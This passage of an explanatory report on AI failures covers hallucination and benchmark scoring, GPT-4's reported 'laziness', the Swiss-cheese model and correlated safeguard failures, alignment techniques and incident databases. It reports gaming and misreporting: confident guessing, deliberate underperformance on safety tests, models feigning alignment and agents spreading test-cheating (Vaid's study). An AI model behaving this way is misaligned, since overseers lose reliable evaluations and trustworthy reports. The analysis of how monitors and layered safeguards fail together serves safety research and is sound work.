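Both kinds of mistake by the judge imply errors in the model's own writing. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects many true statements, a well-calibrated model must put a lot of its probability on statements below the threshold. At most V/E of that probability can go to the V valid statements, so the rest goes to false ones.

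For example, suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about the errors but wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate is 0.5. δ is zero because no date passes the threshold. The formula therefore gives the model a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, just above that minimum.

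Researchers can estimate how often this will happen with facts that follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected the problem to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The 2025 paper extends this to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its formula subtracts corrections, but for birthdays they come to only about one percentage point if the model is well calibrated and there are a billion training examples.

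Unlike the words above, this lets us predict that models will do well on Einstein's birthday and badly on a birthday that appears in a single obituary.

Kalai and colleagues list other sources of error besides rare facts. The likely remedies in the last column are partly taken from their discussion and partly inferred from the causes.

| Cause | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare and follows no pattern | A stranger's birthday | Look it up, or decline to answer |
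| The model is poorly suited to the task | Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Use a model that reasons step by step |
| The training text is wrong | A popular misconception | Correct it in later training |
| The question is unlike the training text | Whether a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers | Train on more varied questions |
| The problem is too hard to compute | Decrypting a message without the key | Decline to answer |

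"Hallucination" explains little about the letter-counting case. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has one D. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. Better perception or more knowledge would not have helped, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and counts correctly.

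The first stage of training makes some falsehoods hard for a pretrained model to avoid, but Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore also need to explain why chatbots keep guessing after the second stage, in which developers try to stop them.

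Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the field grades them as schools grade students. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A developer who wants to lead the rankings therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses.

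"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in advance how sure it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point if it answers, so it should decline. A model that is 95 per cent sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. The paper recommends that existing benchmarks adopt this scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

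The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper doesn't test whether a model trained under the new scoring makes fewer false statements. The scheme also depends on the model's confidence being a reasonable guide to when it is wrong, so a penalty would do little to prevent the high-certainty errors that *HACK* documented.

Later evidence also limits how many errors the rarity of facts can explain. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, most of the frontier models' errors were failures to recall facts they had encoded. Rarity is still a good explanation for errors about private individuals and obscure documents. The argument about grading applies in both cases, because a model that can't recall a fact could also answer that it doesn't know.

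In Reason's terms, a scoring rule that rewards guesses is a latent condition. Benchmark designers created it long before a given user received a false answer. The model is acting as it was trained to when it guesses, so inspecting a single bad answer would not lead an investigator to the rule.

### GPT-4's winter break

In late 2023, users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, began to complain that it was leaving work unfinished. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that some had noticed ChatGPT refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on X, wrote that the change "certainly isn't intentional", and promised to look into a fix.

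According to Science Times (2023), a user called Mike Swoopskee suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. This explanation was somewhat plausible, because ChatGPT's standing instructions included the date and its training text must contain many examples of people delaying work this way.

Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, tested the idea. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. The 477 "May" answers averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 "December" answers averaged 4,086, about 5 per cent less. By a t-test, which compares two averages, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below one in four million. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the results on his blog.

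Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported that he found no difference when he used a more suitable test. That finding is a better reason to doubt the result than his objection to the t-test, because the average of several hundred lengths will roughly follow a bell curve even if the individual lengths don't.

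Even a solid result would not have explained the complaint, because Lynch measured the length of the answers, while users were complaining that the work was incomplete. A program's length doesn't show whether it is complete, since some short programs are finished and some long ones stop before the difficult part.

Semafor pointed out another possible explanation, that shorter answers save OpenAI money, and cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. That would be a motive, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI acted on it. Earlier in the year, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over three months, in some ways for the worse. Some experts suspected that routine fine-tuning had unexpectedly large side effects. James Zou, who had worked on the study, discussed the complaints with the trade publication CIO Dive.

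In January 2024, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo that was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced soon afterwards that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. The company did not explain what it had changed (Business Today, 2024), so outsiders never learned which explanation was right, or whether several were.

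Fortune (2024) described another complaint from the period, in which ChatGPT told a user that it couldn't browse the internet, the user typed "yes you can", and then it could. In the functional terms used for other AI errors, this looks more like a lapse than reluctance, though a supervisor might call it reluctance in a person. ChatGPT already had the ability, and a reminder was enough to get it to use it.

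### Why an answer can stop early

Short or unfinished work from a current model has at least five possible causes, and an engineer can test for each of them.

| Cause | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Length training | Training has rewarded brief answers | Ask explicitly for the complete work, and compare versions of the model |
| Effort setting | A user or developer has chosen a low reasoning budget | Raise the setting and run the task again |
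| Context limit | The output reaches its maximum length, or the scaffold drops part of the task from the input | Read the log to see why the output stopped and what the model received |
| Abandoned reasoning | The model leaves a promising approach for another before finishing it | Give it the abandoned approach and ask it to continue |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model does worse than it can because a low score serves some goal | Compare its scores with and without a reason to score badly |

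"Lazy" is a poor description of every row. A model on a low effort setting is doing what the operator chose, and a context limit may cut off a model partway through good work. Abandoned reasoning can produce a very long answer, so a test that measures only length, like Lynch's, would miss it. Deliberate underperformance comes closest to laziness, since the model could do better, but failing convincingly may take considerable reasoning.

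The remedies have little in common either. Urging the model to try harder could help if training has made it too brief, but it won't raise a limit on output length. A model that deliberately underperforms is a safety problem, because developers use test scores to decide whether it is dangerous. If an engineer records all five cases as "laziness", deliberate underperformance will look as harmless as the other four.

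In the last check, a model might score worse under the changed prompt only because the prompt is longer or more confusing. The engineer therefore needs a third version of the prompt, with a similar amount of extra text that gives the model no reason to fail.

### A psychiatric manual for machines

Watson and Hessami (2025), in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, go much further in borrowing human labels. They model their scheme on the manuals that psychiatrists use for diagnosis, and describe 32 "dysfunctions" on seven axes:

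- Epistemic: failures of knowing, such as inventing facts.
- Cognitive: failures of reasoning, such as getting stuck in a repetitive loop.
- Alignment: departures from human intentions, including being so cautious as to be useless.
- Ontological: confusion about what the system itself is.
- Tool and interface: failures in turning a decision into an action.
- Memetic: failures to resist harmful patterns of information, which may spread between systems.
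- Revaluation: changes to the system's basic values.

The list is based on research literature and public reports of odd AI behaviour. Every entry has diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human counterpart and possible remedies. A pattern qualifies only if it persists and seriously impairs the system, so isolated errors and simple bugs don't count.

"Synthetic Confabulation", on the epistemic axis, is their entry for what most people call hallucination. Its main symptom is fabricating plausible falsehoods. They suggest it could arise when a system fluently imitates text patterns with nothing to ground what it writes. An investigator also has to rule out similar entries. A chatbot that invents a childhood for itself has "Hallucination of Origin", one that gives a misleading account of its own reasoning has "Falsified Introspection", and one that mistakes fiction for fact has "Transliminal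 Simulation Leakage".

Under these rules, a single invented dissertation title would not be enough for a diagnosis. Someone would have to repeat the question, or ask similar ones, and find a pattern. Everyday use of "hallucination" lacks this sensible requirement. Watson and Hessami say their scheme explains in more detail why an AI produces falsehoods, but these entries differ mainly in what the falsehood is about. A wrong birthday and a miscounted letter could both be Synthetic Confabulation, though they have different causes and remedies.

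In a small test, people using the scheme mostly agreed with each other. Twelve volunteers, three of them self-described experts, read 20 short accounts of incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, they picked the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time. One pair of experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

These figures probably make the scheme look better than it is. The volunteers chose from three options instead of 32, and their own votes counted toward the most popular answer. Some of the accounts also made the answer nearly obvious. In one, researchers concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", so volunteers could pick the right option, Falsified Introspection, by matching those words to the form's explanation of it, "Lies about its own reasoning process".

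Other cases in the test were ordinary software faults. In one, an error in how ChatGPT stored data let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In another, a trading program lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. One of the options offered for Knight Capital was "Recursive Curse Syndrome", but an engineer would learn far more from a description of the faulty code. In a third account, Bing's chatbot ended conversations with a fixed line after long chats had triggered safety limits. One of the options was "Bunkering Laconia", the scheme's term for a system that withdraws and becomes terse, but the safety limits mentioned in the account explain the behavior better.

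Watson and Hessami say that the framework is "unequivocally analogical, not literal", and that they aren't claiming machines suffer or are conscious. They defend the analogy by pointing to psychiatry's long experience with persistent, complicated patterns of behaviour. They also acknowledge that their axes overlap and that the categories need much more testing.

Not all press coverage kept the disclaimer. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, reported that scientists had discovered that AIs can have mental illnesses and even go mad. Live Science was more careful and explained that the scheme drew analogies with human psychology. But the scheme is meant partly for policymakers, and many of them are more likely to read coverage like El Cronista's than the paper itself.

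### Are human words worth keeping?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained in 1985 that his colleagues described machines in human terms so often that they no longer noticed the harm this did. The habit has since grown. Ibrahim and Cheng measured it in the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024 (*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, 2025).

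Their measure hides the name of the technology in a sentence and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if "he" or "she" is more probable than "it", and an abstract counts if it contains at least one such sentence. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 to 40 per cent over the two years, and from just over 40 to 48 per cent among papers on language models.

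A pronoun test can show how researchers write but not that their wording misleads them, so for evidence of that Ibrahim and Cheng rely on examples of assumptions that may have narrowed research. One is that human methods suit machines best. Developers usually divide text into pieces of words, which makes models sensitive to spelling errors, and newer methods that use raw bytes have shown promise in avoiding this. Another is that exams written for people are good tests of models. They cite McCoy and colleagues, who predicted errors from how common a piece of text is, which no human exam would measure. The remaining assumptions are that models need to reason about human values to be safe, that human judgements and intentions apply to models' behaviour, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person.

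They object to "hallucination" because it obscures the mechanism. They trace that mechanism to next-token prediction in language models, though they admit this is somewhat simplified. Kalai and colleagues disagree about the mechanism. Their proof applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whether or not it works one token at a time. A model that declines to answer also produces its reply by predicting tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why another model guesses.

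Ibrahim and Cheng also write that whether readers call an output a hallucination depends on whether they find it useful, not on whether it is correct. That may be true of some uses, since an invented detail is welcome in a short story, but it isn't true of the experiments discussed earlier, in which researchers compared each answer with a known fact.

Ibrahim and Cheng's argument is stronger for remedies. If a chatbot flatters its users and developers call this sycophancy, they may respond by prompting it to be more independent or assertive, as they would encourage a timid employee. Treating the flattery as a pattern of language suggests other remedies, and Ibrahim and Cheng report that work taking this approach has linked sycophancy to other failures. They make a similar case about "deception". If a deceptive statement is a kind of role-play, developers have a reason to look at which texts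 the model learned the role from and how later training strengthened it. But calling everything role-play could lead developers to overlook a model that misleads people consistently and in pursuit of a goal.

Ibrahim and Cheng see some value in human comparisons and don't want to abolish them. They credit such comparisons with inspiring some successful techniques, such as prompting models to reason step by step, and accept that they help specialists talk to everyone else. Kalai and colleagues' comparison of a chatbot to a student bluffing in an exam is useful because it leads them to the marking scheme, which people can change. Some national exams, including India's JEE, already deduct marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose the same kind of penalty for language models.

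## Does the Swiss-cheese model describe how AI accidents happen?

In Reason's Swiss-cheese model, as applied to AI, a system's error causes harm only if no safeguard stops it. AI safety researchers often use the model to argue for many safeguards instead of one very good one, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests several independent, overlapping layers of safeguards, so that if one fails the others still work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse.

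### Layers, holes and latent conditions

For the disk-clearing agent, the parts of Reason's picture might look like this:

| Layer | Hole | Latent condition behind the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Training that makes the model follow instructions | The model ignores an instruction from early in a long task | Developers trained it mostly on short tasks |
| Permissions on the agent's account | The account can delete backups | An administrator gave it full access to save time |
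| A second model that checks commands | It does not flag "archive" as important | Nobody gave it a list of the backup folders |
| An engineer who approves deletions | The engineer approves without reading | The agent asks for approval 200 times a day |

The conditions in the last column do no harm until the agent names the wrong folder.

Some proposed layers fit the Swiss-cheese model badly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests safety culture, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. Anomaly detection can stop a hazard on its way through, but a poor safety culture is closer to a latent condition than to a missing barrier, because it weakens the other layers, for instance by making it normal to approve deletions without reading them.

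Self-driving cars are a more established case. In *Are We There Yet?*, a talk on their hazards, Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, presents an "embedded AI Swiss cheese model" and treats the cars' safety as a property of a whole system. In *Deploying AI*, she draws the lesson from self-driving that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation. In Reason's terms, automation turns some active failures into latent ones, because a programmer's error may lie dormant for months before a car meets the situation that triggers it. Cummings also considers maintaining an AI system as important as creating it.

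In cars that only assist the driver, the driver is one of the layers. Cummings says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that her team measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and found that it dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes. Her team also drove cars in automatic mode towards an inflatable pedestrian at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times, and found that one system on the market could not reliably detect it. A real pedestrian is in danger when both layers fail at once, which is more likely late in a long drive. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* lists failures of human oversight as a separate route to harm.

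### How much does independence matter?

Suppose a company puts three safeguards between a chatbot and its users, and each one misses 10 per cent of harmful answers. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability that a harmful answer gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Suppose that some harmful answers get past all three safeguards for the same reason, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the safeguards handles well. Let s be the share of harmful answers that do this, and let q be the chance that a safeguard misses any other harmful answer. Each safeguard still misses 10 per cent overall, so s + (1 − s)q = 0.1. The share of harmful answers that gets past all three is s + (1 − s)q³.

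| Harmful answers that defeat every safeguard (s) | Harmful answers that get past all three | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Same |
| 1% | 1.07% | 11 times as many |
| 5% | 5.01% | 50 times as many |
| 10% | 10% | 100 times as many |

Anyone testing the safeguards one at a time would get the same result in every row, a miss rate of 10 per cent.

A weaker shared cause can also make safeguards fail together. If a tenth of harmful answers are difficult to catch, and each safeguard misses 60 per cent of those and about 4.4 per cent of the rest, each safeguard's overall miss rate is again 10 per cent, but about 2.2 per cent of harmful answers get past all three.

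These figures also help in choosing which safeguard to add next. In the 1 per cent row, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the total only from 1.07 to 1.01 per cent. A much worse safeguard that misses half of all harmful answers, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 0.54 per cent. Dung and Mai reach the same conclusion about research, that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as the others.

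Even if the layers of defence are truly independent, people who want a harmful answer can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts will succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. An AI system may also find gaps by itself. In Reason's model, hazards get through when holes happen to line up, but an agent that is reward hacking may look for the holes. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and transformers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method is insufficient for AI, because a neural network does not divide neatly into such parts and a capable system can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not anticipate.

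### Do language models miss the same things?

Developers often use one language model to check another. This works badly if both make the same error, and researchers now have a fair amount of evidence on how often that happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

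Models can easily make the same errors more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the reason errors coincide doesn't matter to someone using one model to check another. When the researchers used a model's own answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker ones, because the grading model marked an error as correct whenever it had made the same error.

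They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is error. Still, applying to 20 firms gives a candidate far fewer than 20 independent chances.

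Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a stricter measure of similarity from error consistency, the measure used to compare people with image-recognition networks. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

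Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without access to the correct solutions. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after they controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

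Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and a wrong exam answer is not the same as a missed safety problem, so they can't show which row of the table above applies to a given company. But they make the top row hard to believe for safeguards that are all language models, and the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

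Dung and Mai ask a similar question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. For each of seven techniques, they judge which of seven conditions might make it fail.

Three of the cheaper techniques turn out to have much in common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. A variant uses another AI to do the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor's judgements train a stronger model. Dung and Mai think all three could fail if:

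- the model becomes far more capable than its supervisor, or does so suddenly;
- it learns early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

This overlap is unsurprising, because all three techniques rely on the same basic way of building a model. Dung and Mai suggest pairing debate with representation engineering, which differ more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns in a model's activations, such as those linked to dishonesty, and most of the conditions that threaten debate do not threaten it. Both would still be vulnerable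 if good behaviour failed to carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai exempt only one of the seven techniques from that problem, a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is theoretical, and some of its judgements are hard to apply consistently. For example, according to the paper's summary table, deception and collusion do not threaten iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems to solve, but according to the text they might. Sharing a weakness is also less serious than failing on the same occasion, and nobody has measured how often these techniques fail together. The comparison leaves out safeguards outside training, such as monitoring, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they are so different from training techniques.

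### Cheating that spreads between agents

Safeguards and agents that start out independent can lose that independence once they share information. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. No correct program could pass that test, and the instructions forbade writing code to get around it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer on that test. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna.

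Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. Later experiments planted a cheat in the record to test whether its presence caused the cheating. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of gpt-4.1, an older model, from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

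As a rough illustration, if three agents each cheat 7 per cent of the time independently, all three will cheat in about 0.03 per cent of cases. If working from a record that contains the first agent's accepted cheat raises the other two agents' rate to 94 per cent, all three will cheat in about 6 per cent of cases.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. By the standards of the Swiss-cheese model, this was an excellent layer. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that later worked from it copied the method and cheated too.

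One sentence in the team instructions closely resembles a latent condition. It said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which is harmless when the tests are right. With a faulty test, 30 of 68 lone agents that received the sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had neither the sentence nor any earlier work to copy.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so other kinds of rule-breaking may spread more or less easily.

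Warnings worked much better before the check had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the check had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before labelling anything as accepted.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Every accident described so far involved a safeguard that failed or an agent that broke a rule. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents often happen without either. They work in the tradition of systems safety, which treats safety as a product of how people, machines and organisations interact. They say this field has moved beyond the Swiss-cheese model because the model assumes that failures are random.

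One of their examples is a model that American health providers used to decide which high-risk patients should receive extra care. It used patients' health care costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could do the same. The developers had worried about bias but didn't realise that their choice of measure would introduce it.

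An investigator could call that choice a hole in the design review, but probably only in hindsight. James Reason himself worried that latent failures could be identified only in hindsight.

A part that is safe in one system can be dangerous in another. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing cited MCAS's good record in a military tanker as evidence that the software would be safe in the 737 MAX. The MAX version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots.

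The sociologist Charles Perrow took a bleaker view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the book as arguing that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in a system with enough complexity and enough feedback loops. Other researchers responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology and avoid accidents. Dietterich takes the more hopeful lesson that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work like one of these organisations. Perrow's claim is hard to test, since nobody has said exactly how much complexity is enough. It is still a useful warning that every extra safeguard has a downside, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system.

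### Analysing control instead of failure

In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson developed an alternative to Reason's Swiss-cheese model. In her account, accidents happen when a system does not adequately control its own behaviour, whether or not any part has broken. She and John Thomas turned this account into System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous situations before they occur.

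In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stopped Waymo's self-driving cars and caused gridlock. Cummings told Physics Today that the cars were waiting to hear from their remote operators. The table applies the four steps of STPA to this event. Its details are illustrative and go beyond what she described.

| Step | The stalled cars |
|---|---|
| Name the losses and hazards | People, including ambulance crews, cannot get through the city. The hazard is a driverless car standing in the way of traffic |
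| Draw who controls what | The driving software controls the car. Remote operators answer its requests for help. Managers decide how many operators to employ and when a car must ask |
| Find unsafe control actions | The software keeps the car stopped in a junction while it waits for an answer |
| Find how each could arise | Traffic lights fail across the city, hundreds of cars ask for help at once, and the operators cannot keep up |

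STPA requires analysts to specify, for each unsafe action, the controller, the action itself, whether the problem is doing it, not doing it or doing it at the wrong time, the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. Here, the driving software applies the stop command for too long while the car is in a junction and the operators are overloaded, which blocks traffic. That description suggests several remedies, such as having cars leave the junction before asking for help, or having the company limit how many wait at once.

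In this scenario nothing is broken. It is sensible for a car to stop and request help when its software is uncertain, and the remote operators are answering as fast as they can. But the operators are a safeguard, and waiting for them blocks the road. The Swiss-cheese model can't show this well, because a slice can let a hazard through but can't create one. An analyst relying on the model might well recommend another layer of checking, which could make the queue longer.

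Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested whether STPA works for AI more generally in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). They applied it to a statistical model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's basic steps carried over but needed adapting. Losses are harder to define for an image generator than for a plane crash, because people disagree about which of the generator's effects count as harm. It is also harder to describe how a controller makes decisions when it is an opaque model. Rismani and colleagues turned their adaptations into guidelines called PHASE.

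The method takes a lot of work. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met developers monthly for eight months, and she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators. Two analysts could also choose different losses or draw the system's boundary in different places, and would then find different hazards.

Systems safety also suggests remedies that don't depend on predicting the error. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends letting operators act in small steps and making reversible errors visible before they do unacceptable damage. The disk-clearing agent could move folders to a holding area for a week instead of deleting them.

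### How much of the criticism is fair to Reason?

The complaint about random failure applies more to the drawing, in which holes seem to line up by chance, than to Reason's theory. In his theory, one latent condition can weaken several defences at once, as the pressure to keep to schedule may have done on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The assumption that the layers are independent, which lets people multiply 0.1 by itself three times, comes from engineers rather than from Reason.

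Reason also knew that safeguards could cause trouble, and his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, has a chapter on dangerous defences. He returned to the model with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents* (2006), a report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The report discusses the model's limits as well as its value for explaining accidents to people. Justin Larouzée and Jean-Christophe Le Coze traced the model's history in *Good and Bad Reasons* (2020) and argued that some critics had attacked a simplified version and overlooked the work behind it.

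This defence succeeds, but it makes the model less useful to AI developers. If the model is mainly a way of explaining accidents, citing it isn't evidence that a particular set of safeguards will work. To get that evidence, a company has to test the safeguards together. It could run the same 10,000 harmful answers through all three and count how many get past every one. About ten would suggest that the safeguards fail independently, and about 500 would mean that they share a serious weakness. But a similar count that tested the stalled cars one at a time would have missed the problem, because one car asking for help doesn't create a queue.

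## How do incident databases and risk repositories sort AI failures?

An AI company can rerun a failed task and read the logs, but outside researchers and regulators mostly have to rely on public collections of incidents, which nonprofits and international bodies compile largely from news stories. These organizations also sort the incidents into categories, and the number in each category influences which failures other people try to prevent.

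### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors group reports about the same event into one incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A snapshot from 17 June in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) contained 1,505 incidents.

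Reports and incidents are easy to confuse. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The AI Risk Repository* that the database held over 3,000 real-world cases of harm or near harm. That was almost certainly the number of reports, because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) still counted only about 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) had 2,249 records on the same day in June. Its editors also pick entries by hand, but they accept controversies as well as incidents.

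The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which tracks news media and groups stories about the same event. Its total is hard to compare with those of other databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that the monitor contains many duplicates and that users can download only 100 results at a time. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) combined articles from the monitor, AIID and a third news-based collection into a set of 9,705 articles.

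The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that experts have warned about, whether or not they have ever happened. Slattery's team searched for published lists of AI risks and copied every category into one database. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), covers 1,725 risks from 74 lists. A companion project, the AI Incident Tracker, applies the repository's categories to the incidents in AIID.

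### What counts as an incident?

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions that databases and laws use.

| Definition | What it covers | Does it include events that did no harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, involving an AI system | Yes |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Yes |
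| OECD | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No, though the monitor also lists "hazards" |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No |
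| California's SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, or after loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Only for deception |

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, give an example that shows how much the last column matters. A self-driving car can't detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. In one version, it drives through the light and injures a pedestrian. In another, the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second. In a third, the junction is empty. The software fault is the same each time, but the EU definition covers only the first version, and only if the injury is serious. The AIID definition also covers the second. Neither covers the third, although an engineer trying to fix the fault would want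 records of all three.

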